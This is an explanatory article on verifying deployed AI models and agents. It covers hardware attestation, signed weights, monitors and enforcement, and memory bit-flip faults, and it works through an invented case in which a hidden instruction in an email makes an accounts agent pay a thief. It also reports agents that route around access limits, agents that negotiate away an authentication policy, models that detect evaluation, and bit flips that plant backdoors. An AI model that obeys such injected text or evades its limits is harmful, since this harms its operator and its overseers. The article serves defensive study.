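# Runtime verification of AI model behaviour and tool use after deployment

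## What is there to verify once an AI model is running?

Runtime verification of an AI model means checking, while the model is in service, which model is running, whether anyone has altered it, and whether its behaviour stays within set limits. It matters most for AI agents, which act as well as answer, for example by sending emails, editing files or moving money. Engineers have fairly mature cryptographic methods for showing that genuine hardware loaded a particular model and particular software, but those methods finish before the model reads its first input. The model's later behaviour depends on inputs that nobody chose in advance, and evidence about it has to come from other sources.

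### The parts of a deployed system

The central component is the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Serving software loads the weights into memory, runs the computation and passes text in and out. The organisation that runs the system, called the operator, usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A system with just these parts can only produce text.

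A model needs tools to act. A tool call is a structured request from the model for surrounding software to run a function, such as sending an email or a payment. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process for the company's Claude models. The model outputs the name of a tool and a set of arguments, and a separate program reads them, runs the operation and returns the result to the model as further input. This loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. For most tools, that program is part of the customer's own application. For a few, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the loop, and the application usually sees the calls only after they have happened. Who runs the tool matters for verification because whoever executes a call can also inspect, refuse and record it.

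*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts this surrounding program ("scaffolding software") as part of the agent, alongside the model. A trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run.

Suppose a company puts such an agent to work in its accounts department. The company runs the surrounding program itself and rents the model from a provider. The agent reads the shared inbox, looks up suppliers in a database and makes payments through the bank's interface. An email arrives that appears to come from a regular supplier, but its text contains a hidden instruction to send this month's payment to a thief's account. The agent sends the money, even though nobody has changed the weights, the serving software and system prompt are the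 approved versions, and the bank received a well-formed request with valid credentials.

Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. In a letter responding to NIST's notice, Anthropic (2026) explains that it works because the user never sees the malicious text and the agent cannot reliably tell it apart from the legitimate content around it. The accounts agent is an invented example, but a plausible one. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for security controls on agents, describes an invoice with a hidden instruction that makes a financial assistant replace the vendor's bank account with the attacker's. The firm's staff in that example cannot check every invoice by eye.

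### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. According to NIST's *Hash function* glossary entry, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. So if the hash of the weights on a machine matches the one recorded on the day of approval, the file is, for practical purposes, the same.

A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from some data with a secret key and that others can check with the matching public key. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a valid signature provides evidence of who signed the data and that the data have not changed since, and it stops the signer from credibly denying having signed. A signature can be valid even if the signed statement is false.

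An attestation is a signed statement, usually made by hardware, of which software and data that hardware measured on a machine. Measuring mostly means hashing. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. An Attester produces evidence about itself. A Verifier appraises that evidence, typically against reference values. A Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine with its data or let it onto a network.

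The machine often contains a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to prevent even the machine's operator from reading or altering its memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) requires a TEE to provide "a level of assurance" that unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use inside it, change those data, or change the code. These parties may include system administrators, the service provider and the hardware's owner.

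Load-time verification uses these instruments to check the weights and software against approved values before the model starts serving. It begins from a root of trust, a component, usually in hardware, that everyone assumes is correct. Each layer then measures the next. The handover comes when the last measurement is done and the model begins to accept inputs, and the thief's email arrived after that point.

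### Five separate claims

When a vendor describes a running AI system as verified, the word may stand for any of five claims:

1. The system loaded the approved model.
2. The model is still unaltered.
3. This output came from that model.
4. The system's actions were permitted and harmless.
5. The checks covered all of the system's activity.

They are easy to run together, and evidence for one is often weak evidence, or none, for the next.

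Loading the approved model does not guarantee that it stays unchanged. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation of agents that work across several organisations. Before an agent runs, a program compares its model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions, and does not proceed if any of them differ. In the simulation this happens only once, when a request first enters the network, so the check could not catch a later substitution. Runtime integrity means that the weights, code and working memory remain unaltered while the model runs. Ensuring it requires either further checks during the run or a mechanism that makes alteration impossible.

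Nor does an intact model guarantee that a given answer came from it. A provider could load the approved model, leave it untouched, and route half its traffic to a cheaper one on the next machine. Inference verification is the check that the claimed model, with the claimed settings, computed a given output. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, writes the requirement as an equation:

Output = Program(Input)

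This equation holds exactly for the fraudulent payment. The right program ran, its input included the thief's text, and the output is what the model computes from that input. More elaborate evidence can also be valid when the input contains malicious instructions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a scheme that lets an outsider confirm that the hardware's signature is valid, that the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt were in place, that the output is unmodified, that the evaluated file is the submitted file, and that a trusted timestamp predates any dispute. A submission containing a hidden instruction to award full marks would pass all of these checks.

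In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) distinguish "substrate" attestation, which covers hardware and code, from "behavioral" attestation, which would cover what an agent does and which they regard as an open problem. They argue that for software with fixed code and a fixed execution path, attesting the substrate effectively attests the behaviour, whereas an agent's path emerges from reasoning that nobody can fully specify beforehand. This slightly overstates how predictable ordinary software is, since it also misbehaves on inputs its developers did not foresee. But an engineer can often read ordinary code and establish that it never pays an account outside the supplier database, and nobody can yet establish this by inspecting a model's weights.

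A claim about an agent's conduct covers both whether an action was permitted and whether it was harmless. Whether it was permitted depends on a policy, which is a rule about which actions are allowed and when, precise enough for a program to evaluate. A fraudulent payment of £4,000 to an account missing from the supplier database is permitted if the company's policy lets the agent pay any account up to £5,000, but not if the policy requires the account number to match the database. A permitted action can still be harmful, even with no attacker involved. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that finds it can relay a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation, and of another, barred from the personnel system, that deduces salaries from budget documents and offer letters it is allowed to read. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on Google's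 protocol for payments by agents, makes the same point about signed payment mandates, which protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produced the mandate. A transaction can therefore be valid and still not be what the user wanted.

Conversely, a record of properly authorised actions does not establish which model or tools produced them. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) follows a support agent's email through an identity check, a policy decision and a signed log entry, and notes that every step would run identically if someone had replaced one of the agent's software dependencies the day before.

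The remaining thing to verify is coverage, the share of a system's activity that a monitor records. Engineers can link log entries by hashes so that deleting one breaks the chain, but this doesn't reveal actions that were never logged. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which proposes a way to certify agents' actions, treats a complete trace as its strongest deployment assumption, because completeness depends on how the system is built and cryptography does not guarantee it. It argues that the trace will be complete if the component that carries out actions is the only one with the credentials to do so. If the accounts agent can also start an old script that still holds the bank password, its signed log may be genuine and still omit a payment made by that script.

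### Who wants the evidence, and against whom

A customer who rents a model wants to know which model is running, whether it has been tampered with, and whether the outputs came from it. The main threats are the provider, who could save money by substituting a smaller model, and anyone who has broken into the provider's machines. A model's owner may also need protection from the customer, who may try to copy the weights. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships devices containing a valuable model and therefore releases the decryption key only after the device has attested itself. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* lists the relying parties when models run on customers' own hardware: customers who want to contain the model's behaviour, publishers who want to protect their intellectual property, and integrators who want to validate the supply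 chain.

The operator of an agent has the most direct interest in how it behaves. In the accounts case, the company needs protection from strangers who can write to its inbox and from the model's own misreadings, which involve no dishonest party.

Regulators, auditors and courts may need evidence for all five claims, and they need to be able to use it against the operator. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls server-side logs "self-certifying", since the organisation that produces the log also controls the system that could modify it. The accounts department's own trace would be good enough for its finance director to find out what went wrong. But an insurer who suspects that the company edited the trace before filing a claim would want it signed by something the company does not control, and would want some reason to think it is complete.

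### Verifying, monitoring and enforcing

Verification, in the strict sense, means comparing something with a reference and getting a yes-or-no result that another party can reproduce. This works well for hashes of model weights. It also works for some behaviour, where a precise policy exists. For example, *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job, whereas older attestation schemes mostly covered the state of the platform. Readers therefore learn little from the word "attested" unless they know what was measured.

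A monitor is a program or model that watches a run and raises an alarm. It can look for harm that no rule describes, such as a payment that is within limits but unusual for the supplier. Its verdicts are judgements, however, so it will miss some bad actions and flag some harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs or actions that it flags. A monitor does not enforce anything unless it can also block the action. Blocking matters a lot for a bank transfer, because an alarm ten minutes after the payment may only start an attempt to recover the money.

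Enforcement prevents forbidden actions. Microsoft advises treating the model's output as a recommendation and giving authority to a deterministic mediator outside the model. The mediator allows only listed actions, restricts their arguments and frequency, and releases credentials only on approval. Microsoft concedes that this limits what the model can do but does not make every permitted action safe. Enforcement can also depend on verification. In Microsoft's pattern, access to weights and keys is a lease that lapses when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state.

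A rule in the system prompt is much weaker. Kurtz and Krawiecka recount an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents had a stated policy of authenticating each other but, in one run, agreed that only one of them would authenticate the other. The experimenters attributed this to the language model treating the policy as a negotiable instruction.

### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

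In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) regard thorough testing before deployment as valuable but insufficient. They define the post-deployment period as beginning once an AI system is in at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any measurement in that period, potentially continuous, of the system and the components that immediately interact with it. This wide definition includes checks on service quality, effects on people, security and compliance, and it covers alarms as well as verification in the strict sense. The report draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, and much of it concerns the obstacles to monitoring, from missing standards to cost.

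AI models need to be measured after release partly because evaluators mostly work in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Outputs are also typically non-deterministic, so a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in deployment. A deployed system also has many parts besides the model, including servers, tools and classifiers. These parts and users' interactions with the system give attackers many possible targets.

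Even under favourable assumptions, an agent that passes every test may still fail in use. Suppose the company tests its accounts agent on 1,000 independent emails with planted instructions, and the agent resists every one. With no failures in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, here 0.3%, so the result is compatible with three successful frauds in every thousand attempts. An attacker can easily make a thousand attempts. The bound also assumes that real attacks resemble the test emails, but attackers have good reason to write emails that don't.

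## Why do hardware and software trust chains stop when the model starts?

Load-time verification gives a customer fairly strong evidence about what a machine has loaded, and following one load from start to finish shows why it ends at the handover. Suppose the accounts department rents its model from a provider that runs it on a server with two kinds of protection. The Intel processor supports Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which turn a whole virtual machine into a TEE, known as a confidential virtual machine. The NVIDIA GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, runs in confidential-computing mode, which extends the protection to the GPU's memory and to the link between the two chips.

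### One load, step by step

Two mechanisms recur throughout the load. Secure boot checks the signature on each piece of software and refuses to run it if the check fails. Measured boot lets the software run but records its hash, so that somebody else can judge it later. TDX keeps most of these records in four registers called RTMRs, which start at zero. enclaive's *Attestation Report*, a page from a vendor of confidential-computing software, gives the rule for adding to them:

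RTMR[i] = SHA384(RTMR[i] || value)

SHA384 is a hash function and || joins two strings. Each new value depends on the previous one, so software that loads later can add entries but cannot remove earlier ones.

The load begins with immutable code and keys inside the chips. On the processor, the hardware attests to the TDX module. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes this module as the software that manages and runs the protected virtual machines. On the GPU, the load starts from boot code in read-only memory and a secret key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. Nothing measures these first components, which form the root of trust.

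On the GPU, each security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the next one's firmware before starting it. With TDX, the processor hashes the virtual machine's initial memory, including its virtual firmware, into a separate register called MRTD. A remote party may conclude that the virtual machine began in the approved state. The physical host has its own firmware and operating system, but the remote party does not need to trust them. Intel presents TDX as a way to make the guarantee independent of the cloud's firmware, software, devices and operators.

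The virtual firmware then measures the operating system. In enclaive's description, configuration data go into RTMR0, and the kernel, boot parameters and initial file system go into RTMR1. Phala, another vendor, puts the kernel in RTMR1 but the boot parameters and initial file system in RTMR2. So a verifier cannot interpret the register values without knowing which software stack produced them. With the right reference values, the remote party learns that a particular kernel booted with particular settings.

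The operating system starts a container, a package that holds the serving program and everything it depends on. The model provider signs the container, and Phala's stack records a measurement of the application in RTMR3. Software inside the virtual machine makes this measurement, so the measurement is only as trustworthy as the layers below that software. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives sample settings that disable remote login and the administrator's command line on an AMD machine, which removes two easy ways of changing the system after the measurement. The remote party can conclude that the approved serving program started.

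*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of GPU attestation. It reconstructs the process on an H100 GPU with an AMD host, because NVIDIA has published little about the internals. A verifier inside the virtual machine requests a report from the GPU, which contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or configuration. The GPU signs the report with a key derived from its burned-in secret and from measurements of its firmware. The verifier follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with NVIDIA whether any have been revoked, and compares every record with the allowed values. If every check passes, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, and the remote party can conclude that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware.

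The GPU report is not enough by itself because trust in the GPU depends on the processor's TEE, so Intel recommends attesting both together. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* also advises customers to turn on secure boot, because the GPU driver sets up the secure session with the GPU and must be genuine.

The serving program then checks the weights by hashing the files and comparing the result with a value signed by the model provider. If the expected hash or the provider's public key is part of the measured container, the earlier measurements also cover this check. The remote party can conclude that the files match the approved ones, provided the program behaves as its source code specifies.

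The weights arrive encrypted, and the machine receives the decryption key only if this evidence passes verification. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a number used only once. The virtual machine returns evidence from the processor, the GPU and its own software, bound to that nonce so that nobody can reuse an old report. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values and policy, and if it passes, a key service sends the key over a secure channel. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, notes that attestation does nothing for security if the results only go into a log that nobody checks.

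NVIDIA's sequence ends when the service starts accepting requests, a step that includes no measurement. When the thief's email reaches the model, the provider and the customer gain no new evidence.

The customer can also do some of the checking. The model developer Cohere supplies a program for its service on AMD processors that checks the processor's evidence on the customer's machine and relies on NVIDIA's service only for the GPU. However, the customer would be comparing hashes of software it has probably never seen. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit, and it suggests publishing the deployed software together with a public log. The log stops the operator from deploying a malicious version and hiding it afterwards, but it does not guarantee that anybody inspects the software.

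### The software-only alternative

Many deployments have no such hardware and rely on signed model files. The publisher hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. Before loading the model, the serving program recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and refuses to start if anything differs. This takes little computation and works on any computer. It catches a corrupted download, a file that an attacker has swapped in a public repository, and last month's version loaded by mistake.

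It also assumes an honest host. Whoever administers the machine can remove the check from the serving program, make the program report success regardless, or change the weights in memory after the check has passed. A remote customer would see the same message in every case. If the accounts department had downloaded a model to its own server, signatures would be a reasonable safeguard, because the company has no motive to deceive itself. But signatures offer the company little protection against a dishonest provider. The TDX chain addresses this problem because its evidence comes from a processor whose signing key the provider is not supposed to possess.

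Neither arrangement shows that the approved files were good in the first place. Microsoft separates attestation, which covers the machine on which a model runs, from provenance, which covers where the model came from and how it was built. Either can fail without the other, as when an approved machine loads poisoned weights or a sound model runs on a compromised machine. A signature on the weights also doesn't necessarily show that the system that produced them was in an approved state.

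### What the hardware chain excludes, and at what price

The case for load-time checks is still strong. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several threats that the scheme counters, including a host administrator reading the virtual machine's memory, an attacker copying unencrypted weights from disk, and ordinary debugging tools attached to the running system. With the weights check in place, the chain also rules out modified serving software and the substitution of a cheaper or altered model for the approved one. Without these protections, a dishonest operator could carry out such attacks with little effort and without being noticed. After the fraudulent payment, the accounts department could rule out the possibility that its provider had loaded the wrong model and focus on the email.

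Outsiders cannot check every part of this protection. Gu and colleagues scanned the GPU's control registers from the host to see what the confidential mode hides. About 99.8% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of them do. The researchers do not claim that these registers are exploitable, but they ask NVIDIA to explain why the registers need to stay visible.

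The running cost looks low on recent hardware. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without protection on one TDX machine with eight B200 GPUs:

| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, with optimised and patched serving software | under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
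| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Serving software or workloads poorly suited to the protected mode | 30–40% |

The slowdown comes from communication, while the arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. The processor submits each piece of work to the GPU over an encrypted command channel, which raises the time per submission from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test that imitated text generation with about 181 separate submissions per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all the submissions once and replayed them as a single unit, the slowdown fell to 4%. Blackwell machines with several GPUs also encrypt the traffic between the GPUs, which adds a second delay. This delay grows with the share of time the GPUs spend exchanging data, so training slows more than serving.

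These figures deserve some caution because both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they measured only one machine. They did not measure how long attestation and start-up take or test whether the protection works. The paired design is still a good one, because an early uncontrolled run had shown a 16% loss for a workload whose true loss was 2%.

Attestation can also make systems less reliable. Google Cloud lists a known fault in which GPU attestation reports a mismatched measurement and the customer has to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again. The Trusted Computing Group worries about larger-scale failures, since one wrong attestation result could lead to hardware worth millions being condemned.

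All of this depends on the hardware's signing keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. According to The Hacker News (2025), these included attestation keys "from fully updated machines in trusted status". Anyone with such a key can sign a report that describes a protected machine while running the model on an unprotected one. The verifier would find a valid signature and approved measurements, and the key service would release the weights. SecurityWeek reports that the extracted keys also let an attacker defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads without a TEE.

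Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, the family that includes the processor in Asad and Grunseid's machine. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release mitigations.

The attack requires physical access to the server, so the thief who emailed the accounts department could not have used it. The provider or its data centre could, and those are the parties the customer wanted evidence against. NVIDIA's documents differ on whether such attacks are in scope. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against devices inserted on the memory bus as a goal, while the *Trust & Threat Model* excludes all physical attacks. Revoking a key helps only after someone discovers that it has leaked. Until then, a remote customer should probably trust the attestation no more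 than it trusts whoever has access to the building.

### The state can change after the measurement

Even with secret keys and uncompromised hardware, a measurement only shows a system's state at the time it was taken. Security engineers call the general problem "time of check to time of use", where a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program uses it as if the check still held.

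Asking for a new report does not necessarily help. The nonce shows that the processor signed the report recently, but the measurements in it may be old. MRTD describes the virtual machine's initial memory, and an RTMR changes only when software adds an entry to it. Suppose an attacker uses a malformed request to exploit a flaw in the serving program and rewrites part of the program in memory so that it replaces the account number in every payment the model requests. The attacker's code adds no entry to any RTMR. A report made after the attack would contain the same measurements as one made before it, with a valid signature and a fresh nonce, and the weights on disk would still have the right hash.

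Memory encryption doesn't stop this attack either, because the altered code runs inside the protected virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the scheme does not protect against vulnerable serving software inside that machine. Another NVIDIA documentation page states that attestation verifies that no unauthorised process can read data or change inputs or outputs. That claim is too strong unless the approved software has no exploitable flaws.

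Hardware designers can close part of the gap by preventing changes after loading. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that once a GPU has loaded its firmware, the hardware blocks any modification until the next reset, so the firmware measurement remains accurate. Other layers can still change while the system runs. The Linux kernel documentation describes how an administrator can update the TDX module on a running machine, and a report made before the update then describes a module that is no longer in use. Gu and colleagues found that the host could read and alter some of the bookkeeping data that accompany commands to the GPU. An attacker could not change the encrypted commands, but might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. Physical faults can also alter the weights in memory without any attacker.

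Microsoft's renewable lease on keys and weights limits how long a detected change can do damage. But it would not have lapsed in the example of the rewritten serving program, because none of the measured values changed.

### The hash is the same for every response

The fraud in the accounts department needed no change of state at all, so it illustrates a separate reason why the chain stops. Write W for the weights, x for the input and r for any random numbers that the serving program draws when it chooses words. For an output y, the equation Output = Program(Input) then becomes

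y = f(W, x, r)

where f is the computation that the serving program performs. Load-time verification establishes f and W, the latter through its hash. The input x comes later, from whoever can write to the inbox. With a genuine invoice as x, y is a request to pay the supplier. With the thief's email as x, y is a request to pay the thief. The hash of W is identical in both cases and therefore cannot distinguish between them.

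Nobody can list a model's responses in advance either. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, about the length of a long email. The weights determine how the model responds to each one, so anyone who approves the weights accepts all of these responses after seeing at most a tiny sample.

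The two reasons are independent. If a machine's memory provably could not change while the model ran, measurements would not go stale, but the agent would still pay the thief. If a model only ever received one fixed input and drew no random numbers, its owner could run it once and approve the answer, and the hash would then be enough to establish how the model would behave. However, somebody could still tamper with the memory before the next run. Better hardware can therefore help a great deal with stale measurements, but hardly at all with the problem that a hash does not establish a model's behaviour.

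If an auditor has tested the model with a given hash, a customer whose provider attests that hash knows that the test results apply to the model it is using. This is probably the most valuable contribution that load-time verification makes to assessing a model's behaviour. But the customer learns only what the auditor established. If the auditor tested the model on emails with planted instructions, the customer gets only a statistical bound on the failure rate for similar emails. A proof that the model never follows a planted instruction would also apply to any model with the same hash, but nobody has such a proof.

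Signing the inputs does not help either. Microsoft points out that a signature on a document can show where it came from without showing that it is safe for a model to interpret. The thief might even have broken into the supplier's real account and sent the email from there. Checking the agent's identity is also not enough, because *Attestation is All You Need* notes that a hijacked authorised agent still presents valid credentials.

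### Attesting properties instead of code

Long before language models, researchers recognised that identifying a program is not enough to know how it will behave. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) argued that a program's hash reveals little about what the program does, and that every patch produces a new hash that verifiers must track. They proposed that hardware attest only a trusted language virtual machine, of the kind that runs Java programs. This virtual machine would examine the application's code, monitor it as it runs, and attest to the properties that a remote party had asked about. In one of their examples, any version of a file-sharing program would pass if it followed its network's rules, whatever its hash.

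*Remote Attestation to Dynamic System Properties* (Kil, Sezer and colleagues, 2009) addressed the problem of stale measurements with a system that repeatedly checked a running program for signs of corruption. Some checks concerned structure, such as whether stored return addresses still pointed to plausible places in the program's code. Others concerned data, such as whether certain variables still had their normal relation to each other. These checks might well catch an attacker who had taken over the serving program in memory, provided the attack disturbed one of the properties being checked.

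Neither system would have flagged the fraudulent payment. The serving program processes the thief's email like any other request. It reads tokens, multiplies them through the same matrices and emits other tokens. The return addresses are intact, the variables have normal values and every piece of data has the right type. The model wrongly treated a sentence in an email as an instruction from its employer, but no variable in the serving program represents the difference between the two. An engineer who wanted to check for that difference would first have to find out where, if anywhere, the weights encode it.

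Haldar and colleagues' approach could have expressed the simpler rule that payments may go only to accounts in the supplier database. That rule concerns the program's outgoing messages, so a checker can apply it without understanding the model. It would have stopped this theft, but not a hidden instruction to pay a genuine supplier twice.

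## Is the loaded model still the one that was checked?

The load-time checks compare the weights with approved values once, and the provider may then keep the model running for weeks. During that time, the accounts agent's answers depend on data and code that could change without affecting the hash of the files on disk. The GPU's memory holds a working copy of the weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results (keys and values) for the tokens the model has already read so that the GPU doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The processor and GPU also both run programs that could follow a path through their code that their developers didn't intend.

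### Flipped bits in the weights

Much of the evidence that weights can change in GPU memory comes from research on a fault called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a row of cells, and accessing one row very frequently can disturb the charge in nearby rows until a bit flips. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to write, including data belonging to another customer on the same GPU.

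Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, gave the first demonstration on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and switched error correction off. They found eight bit flips across four sections of the memory and used them against five image-recognition models. A single flip lowered accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, depending on the model. On the project's website, they report a fall in accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

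One bit can do this much damage because the weights were stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which a few of the bits form an exponent that sets the number's scale. If the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.01 flips, the weight becomes about 655, which distorts the calculations that follow.

An accounts agent with that much damage would probably produce nonsense, and the staff would notice. Subtler changes are more worrying. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) cites experiments in which physical bit flips planted a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in a neural network, or made a language model in GPU memory comply with requests it had been trained to refuse.

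Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With error correction off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with about 16 in the GPUHammer work. They could turn error correction on only for the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three did not offer the option. On that card, with error correction on, they recorded 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. They used the missed error to gain administrator rights on the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) states that this takeover works on all four cards with error correction on, but the researchers demonstrated it only on the A6000.

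The evidence for data-centre GPUs is much weaker. Lin and colleagues ran the same attack on several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30, and found no flips. The A30 has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type used in large data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, and according to Yamamoto and Matsuura nobody has shown Rowhammer flips on any GPU with HBM. These cards may still be vulnerable, because the tests covered only one gigabyte per card and a more sophisticated attack might succeed. Lin and colleagues also note that the A100 and later server GPUs still use the same class of error correction, so a triple flip could get past it if an attacker managed to produce one. Known attacks of this kind are not an immediate concern if the accounts department's provider uses an H100 for its protected server, but they would be if it served a small model from a shared A6000.

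### Wrong answers with the weights untouched

Every request to the accounts agent begins with the same system prompt. Many serving programs therefore compute the KV cache for that prompt once and let all requests read the same copy, a technique called prefix caching. A flipped bit in this copy can affect every later request until the serving program discards the block of cache containing it.

Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how often this produces wrong answers. They ran Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open language model, on the serving program vLLM. They flipped one bit at a time in the cached system prompt, at 30 randomly chosen places, and compared the answers before and after. They flipped either the sign of a number or the highest bit of its mantissa, the part that holds its digits. The mantissa flips gave the following results for answers that had been correct before the flip:

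| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 13% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6% |
| Trivia questions | 0.5% | 0.3% | 59% |

Sign flips gave similar figures. On another task, the system prompt told the model to decline requests for medical advice. Eleven of the 30 mantissa flips led it to refuse and then give a medical opinion, but on only two of the requests.

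Some of this harm is hard to separate from ordinary variation. Language models can give different answers when the server groups requests differently, and this alone made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong. The automatic scoring of the trivia answers also rejected some acceptable rewordings, and the harmful share fell from 59% to 47% when the researchers read the answers themselves.

Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without the damage. The resulting errors look like ordinary mistakes, so the researchers recommend checking the cache instead of watching the outputs. If the accounts agent behaved similarly, a flip would rarely change the decision on a clear invoice but might change it on an ambiguous one. At a harm rate of 0.3%, a damaged block that served 10,000 requests would turn about 30 otherwise correct answers into wrong ones.

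The researchers made these flips in software, so the study measures the consequences of a fault but not its likelihood. Nobody has shown a physical attack that places a flip in a long-lived shared block. The vLLM maintainers declined the researchers' security report because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. They may be right, but the proposed remedy caused a negligible loss of speed in the researchers' earlier tests. The serving program computes a checksum (a short value derived from the data) when it stores a block, and recomputes it before each use. In those tests, this caught all 120 injected flips with no false alarms.

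A bit flip between the check and the use still gets through, but it can affect only one batch of requests. The checksum also can't detect a block that was wrong from the start. If altered weights produce a faulty cache, the serving program will compute a matching checksum for the faulty data.

### Error correction and repeated hashing

Error-correcting memory (ECC) is the most widely available defence against flipped bits. On the Ampere workstation cards, the GPU appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. With this byte, it can correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. If three or more bits flip, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value and continue. According to Lin and colleagues, ECC takes up 6.25% of memory and causes a slowdown of up to 10%.

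After an error that it can detect but not correct, the A6000 takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running program, which can use the corrupted data in the meantime. Because of this delay, Lin and colleagues judged 26 of the 94 detected errors suitable for an attack. The GPU also needs a reset after the program is stopped. In their tests such errors occurred about once an hour, so an attacker could also use them to keep a shared card out of service.

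An administrator can monitor the card's count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may be a sign of an attack. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA recommends this monitoring along with error correction, memory isolation and restrictions on untrusted programs. But the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an error that the hardware misses does not trigger the mechanism that retires damaged rows of memory.

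Error correction only helps ensure that memory returns what a program last wrote there. If an attacker takes over the serving program and writes new weights, the GPU computes valid check bytes for them. To catch this, the provider would have to hash the copy in GPU memory again while the model runs and compare the result with the hash of the approved weights.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose hashing the model on the GPU. They write that an ordinary processor can take several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model, and that moving data between the processor and the GPU creates more opportunities for tampering. In their design, the GPU hashes many pieces of the model in parallel and arranges the results in a tree, where each higher hash covers the hashes below it. The top hash covers the whole model, but the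 operator can also recheck a single layer (one of the successive blocks of weights that process the data in turn) without hashing the rest.

They claim that this reduces signing from minutes to seconds and that verification adds less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The second figure looks optimistic, because reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond at 1 terabyte per second, the low end of the GPU memory bandwidth they give. Still, the overhead could be acceptable. One of their examples repeats the check every 30 seconds. At 1 terabyte per second, each full pass over a 100-gigabyte model would occupy the memory for at least 0.1 seconds, or about 0.3% of the time, not counting the time to compute the hashes.

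The bigger problem is that an attacker who controls the software on the GPU could currently return the approved hash without computing it. Spoczynski and Melara acknowledge that their design provides neither hardware attestation nor tamper-proof verification on current hardware. They expect both from TDX Connect, which extends Intel's protected virtual machines to attached devices such as GPUs. Their claim that hashing on the GPU removes the gap between check and use seems too strong, since the weights remain in ordinary memory after the hash and could change before the next one.

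### Checking a few layers at a time

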